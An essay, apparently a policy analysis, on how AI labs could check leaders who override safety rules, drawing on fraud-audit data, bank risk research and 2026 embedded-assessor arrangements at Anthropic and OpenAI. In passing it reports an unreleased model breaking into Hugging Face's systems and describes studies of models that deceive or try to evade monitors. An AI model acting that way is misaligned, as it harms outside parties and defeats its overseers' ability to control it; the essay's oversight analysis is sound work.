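Examiners named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, second only to a lack of controls (33%). Overrides made up about the same share at every rank. One reason the share wasn't higher among executives may be that ACFE's category isn't limited to managers, so it could include a cashier who borrows a supervisor's password. Examiners also had to choose a single main weakness, and in a fifth of the executive cases they chose "poor tone at the top", which may describe much the same behavior.

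The data include only frauds that somebody noticed, investigated and reported to ACFE, which acknowledges that they don't represent all occupational fraud. If companies called in an examiner whenever cash went missing from a till, but investigated executives only when hundreds of thousands of dollars were gone, the executives' median loss would be high even if most executive fraud were petty. Executives also control larger sums. The ninefold gap therefore doesn't measure how much more dishonest executives are, or how much of the loss came from override. All of these people were also stealing or cheating for personal gain, which is rarely true of someone who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot.

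The most useful finding for AI rules is how the frauds were caught. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors, who work for the company, found 15%. Outside auditors found no more than 3%, despite the tests described above. The comparison is a little unfair to outside auditors, who look only for errors large enough to matter to investors and may deter frauds that never enter the data. But it suggests that a company can't rely on a yearly outside audit to discover what its executives are doing.

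### Blocks, second signatures and reporting lines

A check on leaders is stronger when it closes more of the ways around a rule and when whoever can remove it is more independent of them. A technical block with no executive exemption does fairly well at closing ways around a rule. If a filter stops the finance chief's laptop from reaching a banned chatbot, as it does the analyst's, nobody has to confront her. She can still use her own phone, but the easiest kind of violation is gone. A lab could similarly build its release software to require a signed safety review before publishing a model, although the software would also accept a review that somebody signed under pressure.

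But an administrator who works for the technology chief can switch off a block in a minute. A leader can also ask for an exception, as CISA's acting director did.

Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for a leader to override a security rule, but mainly when the leader doesn't control that person. Suppose the technology chief presses an administrator to lift a block, and there is an 80% chance that he gives in (all figures here are invented). If the second approver also reports to her and is just as likely to give in, the chance that both do is 64%, assuming they decide independently. They probably wouldn't, because approving is easier after a colleague has signed. If the second approver instead answers to the board's audit committee and has only a 10% chance of giving in, the technology chief's chance of success falls to 8%, on the same assumption.

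Two approvers can also agree to break the rule together. Two or more people took part in 49% of the fraud cases in ACFE's data. The median loss in those cases was $224,000, compared with $55,000 when one person acted alone, although bigger frauds may simply need more people.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the joint approval requirement could not stop the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer from accepting a risk if they both wanted to.

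A company could also move the CISO out of the technology chief's department and have him report to the board. This is the most direct remedy for pressure, because the people whose requests he refuses would no longer decide his pay.

The best evidence for such checks comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score took into account whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, higher scores also went with better returns and a lower risk of extreme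 losses.

Cautious banks may be more willing to hire a powerful risk officer, so the officers may not deserve all the credit. The study also can't show what changing the reporting line alone would achieve, because its score combines pay, rank and board oversight. A CISO who formally reports to the board may not be much more independent than before if he earns a fraction of the technology chief's pay and still has to ask the finance chief for his budget. Giving only the board the power to fire him or cut his pay would do more to protect his independence.

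The board can also remove this check at any time, or accept a risk over the CISO's objection. Either is better than a secret override, because the directors at least know what they have accepted.

### Internal audit and whistleblowers

An internal audit team checks whether a company's procedures work, and reports to the board instead of senior management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that AI labs should have one, mainly because it could find risk management practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He accepts that this may not be enough, but considers it an obvious first step because other industries already do it.

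A lab's safety staff might test whether a model can help someone break into a power company's network. An internal auditor would check whether they finished that test before leaders approved the release, whether anybody changed the conclusion after a meeting with an executive, and whether the written reasons for the release match the evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't easily act as the auditor because it takes part in the decisions it would have to audit.

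An audit can expose a violation, an exception that outlived its end date, or a risk acceptance that somebody signed after the fact. It works best if leaders can't prepare for it. In ACFE's fraud cases, organizations that did surprise audits had half the median losses of those that didn't, though only 44% did them. Well-run companies are probably more likely to do surprise audits, so the audits may not account for the whole difference. Executives who control the audit team's budget can weaken this check without formally abolishing it.

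Whistleblower channels also work by making detection and punishment more likely, though they can't stop a release. The fraud data suggest that employees often know what auditors miss. Organizations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to detect the fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one, though again the two groups may have differed in other ways.

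Who reads the reports matters, because employees will soon stop sending complaints about the technology chief if they go to someone in her department. A large lab in California can't close its reporting channel, because state law requires one.

AI companies could also copy auditors' practice of questioning employees directly. An employee who would never start a complaint against a chief executive may still answer a question that an auditor asks everyone. After each release, an internal auditor could ask every tester in private whether anyone had pressed them to hurry or soften a result. Some would still say no out of fear, but testers would not have to raise the matter themselves, which Milliken and colleagues' interviewees found so difficult.

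### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with standing access inside a lab and agreed terms for publishing findings. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in such evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Altman also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI after details of the Hugging Face attack shook the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

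Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Tests before release also reveal little about a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it evaluates AI models, but the Hugging Face attack is a good example of the problem.

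Anthropic announced access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

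OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. The table compares two of them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
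| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | A report that can't include results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's task as finding out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the plans for METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire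 will study models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can also delay publication. Its September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before a report comes out, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". A short delay is sensible if a report describes a security flaw that criminals could use. It's harder to justify if the assessors found that a leader skipped a test, and a delay beyond the launch date would make that finding useless to anyone who wanted to stop the release.

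### How independent are the assessors?

Several researchers told NPR that OpenAI's program falls far short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

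The limits on conversations matter more for overrides than for most other subjects. A tester who was pressed by an executive to change a result is unlikely to say so if the company has to know about the conversation first. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. It may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but readers could then only guess at the facts.

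Redactions can be extensive even when a lab has no veto. Under older terms, Anthropic could veto publication of a review released on October 20 and redact anything in it, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it redacted nothing. In METR's study of research speed two weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. The redactions probably differed because the October reviewers saw only an internal report, while the November team saw far more confidential data.

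In November, METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that study, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. Readers can't easily tell which terms will apply to the next report.

One of Transluce's terms closely follows the accountants' advice. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The directors will therefore receive findings that OpenAI's executives can't edit. The public will get less because Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. Its public report would leave out a model like the unreleased one that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

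The assessors at OpenAI also study the behavior of models, not leaders. If Apollo Research finds that a model tries to evade its monitors, that is important, but it doesn't show whether the chief executive knew and overruled somebody. The team might come across an override in the records, but finding one isn't its job. Amodei's proposal suits the problem better because it explicitly includes checking whether a lab keeps its commitments.

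Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, so the comparison makes the arrangement sound more binding than it is. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and because METR has too few staff and would fail the independence rules for accountants. Those rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

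His criticism of METR's authority is correct, but "no" is too strong an answer overall. In November, METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own research speed, so its ties to Anthropic haven't kept it quiet. It also takes no money from Anthropic, whereas accounting firms collect fees from the companies they audit. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would publicly embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, although a lab facing a serious scandal might accept that embarrassment.

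### What the checks leave open

| Check | What it can do about the five routes | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical block | Stops violations on company systems | Administrators, on the technology chief's orders |
| Approval by two people | Stops violations and exceptions by one person acting alone | Whoever writes the approval rules |
| Security head who reports to the board | Reduces pressure from executives | The board |
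| Internal audit | Exposes violations, expired exceptions and late risk acceptances | The board, or executives who control its budget |
| Whistleblower channel | Exposes violations and pressure | The company, unless the law requires the channel |
| Embedded assessors | Expose whatever falls within the agreed scope | The lab |

None of the six prevents an authorized leader from accepting a risk openly or getting a rule changed. A waiting period would help with rule changes. If changes took effect only 60 days after approval, Anthropic couldn't have relied on the security standard it had narrowed eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The waiting period would also have to apply to changes to itself, or leaders could abolish it first. It would sometimes delay a good correction, so a lab might reasonably exempt changes that make a rule stricter.

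### Where the comparison with auditing fails

An accountant can tell a company that it recorded a sale in the wrong quarter, because accounting standards define when a sale counts. AI risk has no such standards. Nobody has settled what share of dangerous requests a model must refuse, or how to measure whether AI has doubled the speed of research. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations either. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but AEF-1 doesn't define how safe a model has to be. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

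The auditors' test for biased estimates also works poorly for catastrophes. A finance chief's forecast of unpaid bills proves right or wrong within a year or so. Suppose a lab puts the chance that its models cause a catastrophe at 1% a year, and a critic puts it at 5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 90% if the lab is right and still 60% if the critic is, so even a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lab's estimate. Auditors could learn more from smaller predictions, such as a lab's claim that outsiders won't break a particular safeguard within a month of release.

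Checking whether leaders followed the procedure is easier because people don't have to agree on how dangerous a model is. With access to the right records, an auditor could find out who approved Astra's release, whether the Safety Advisory Group objected, and whether the test results arrived before the decision. But she couldn't use accepted standards to show that a 91.5% refusal rate was high enough.
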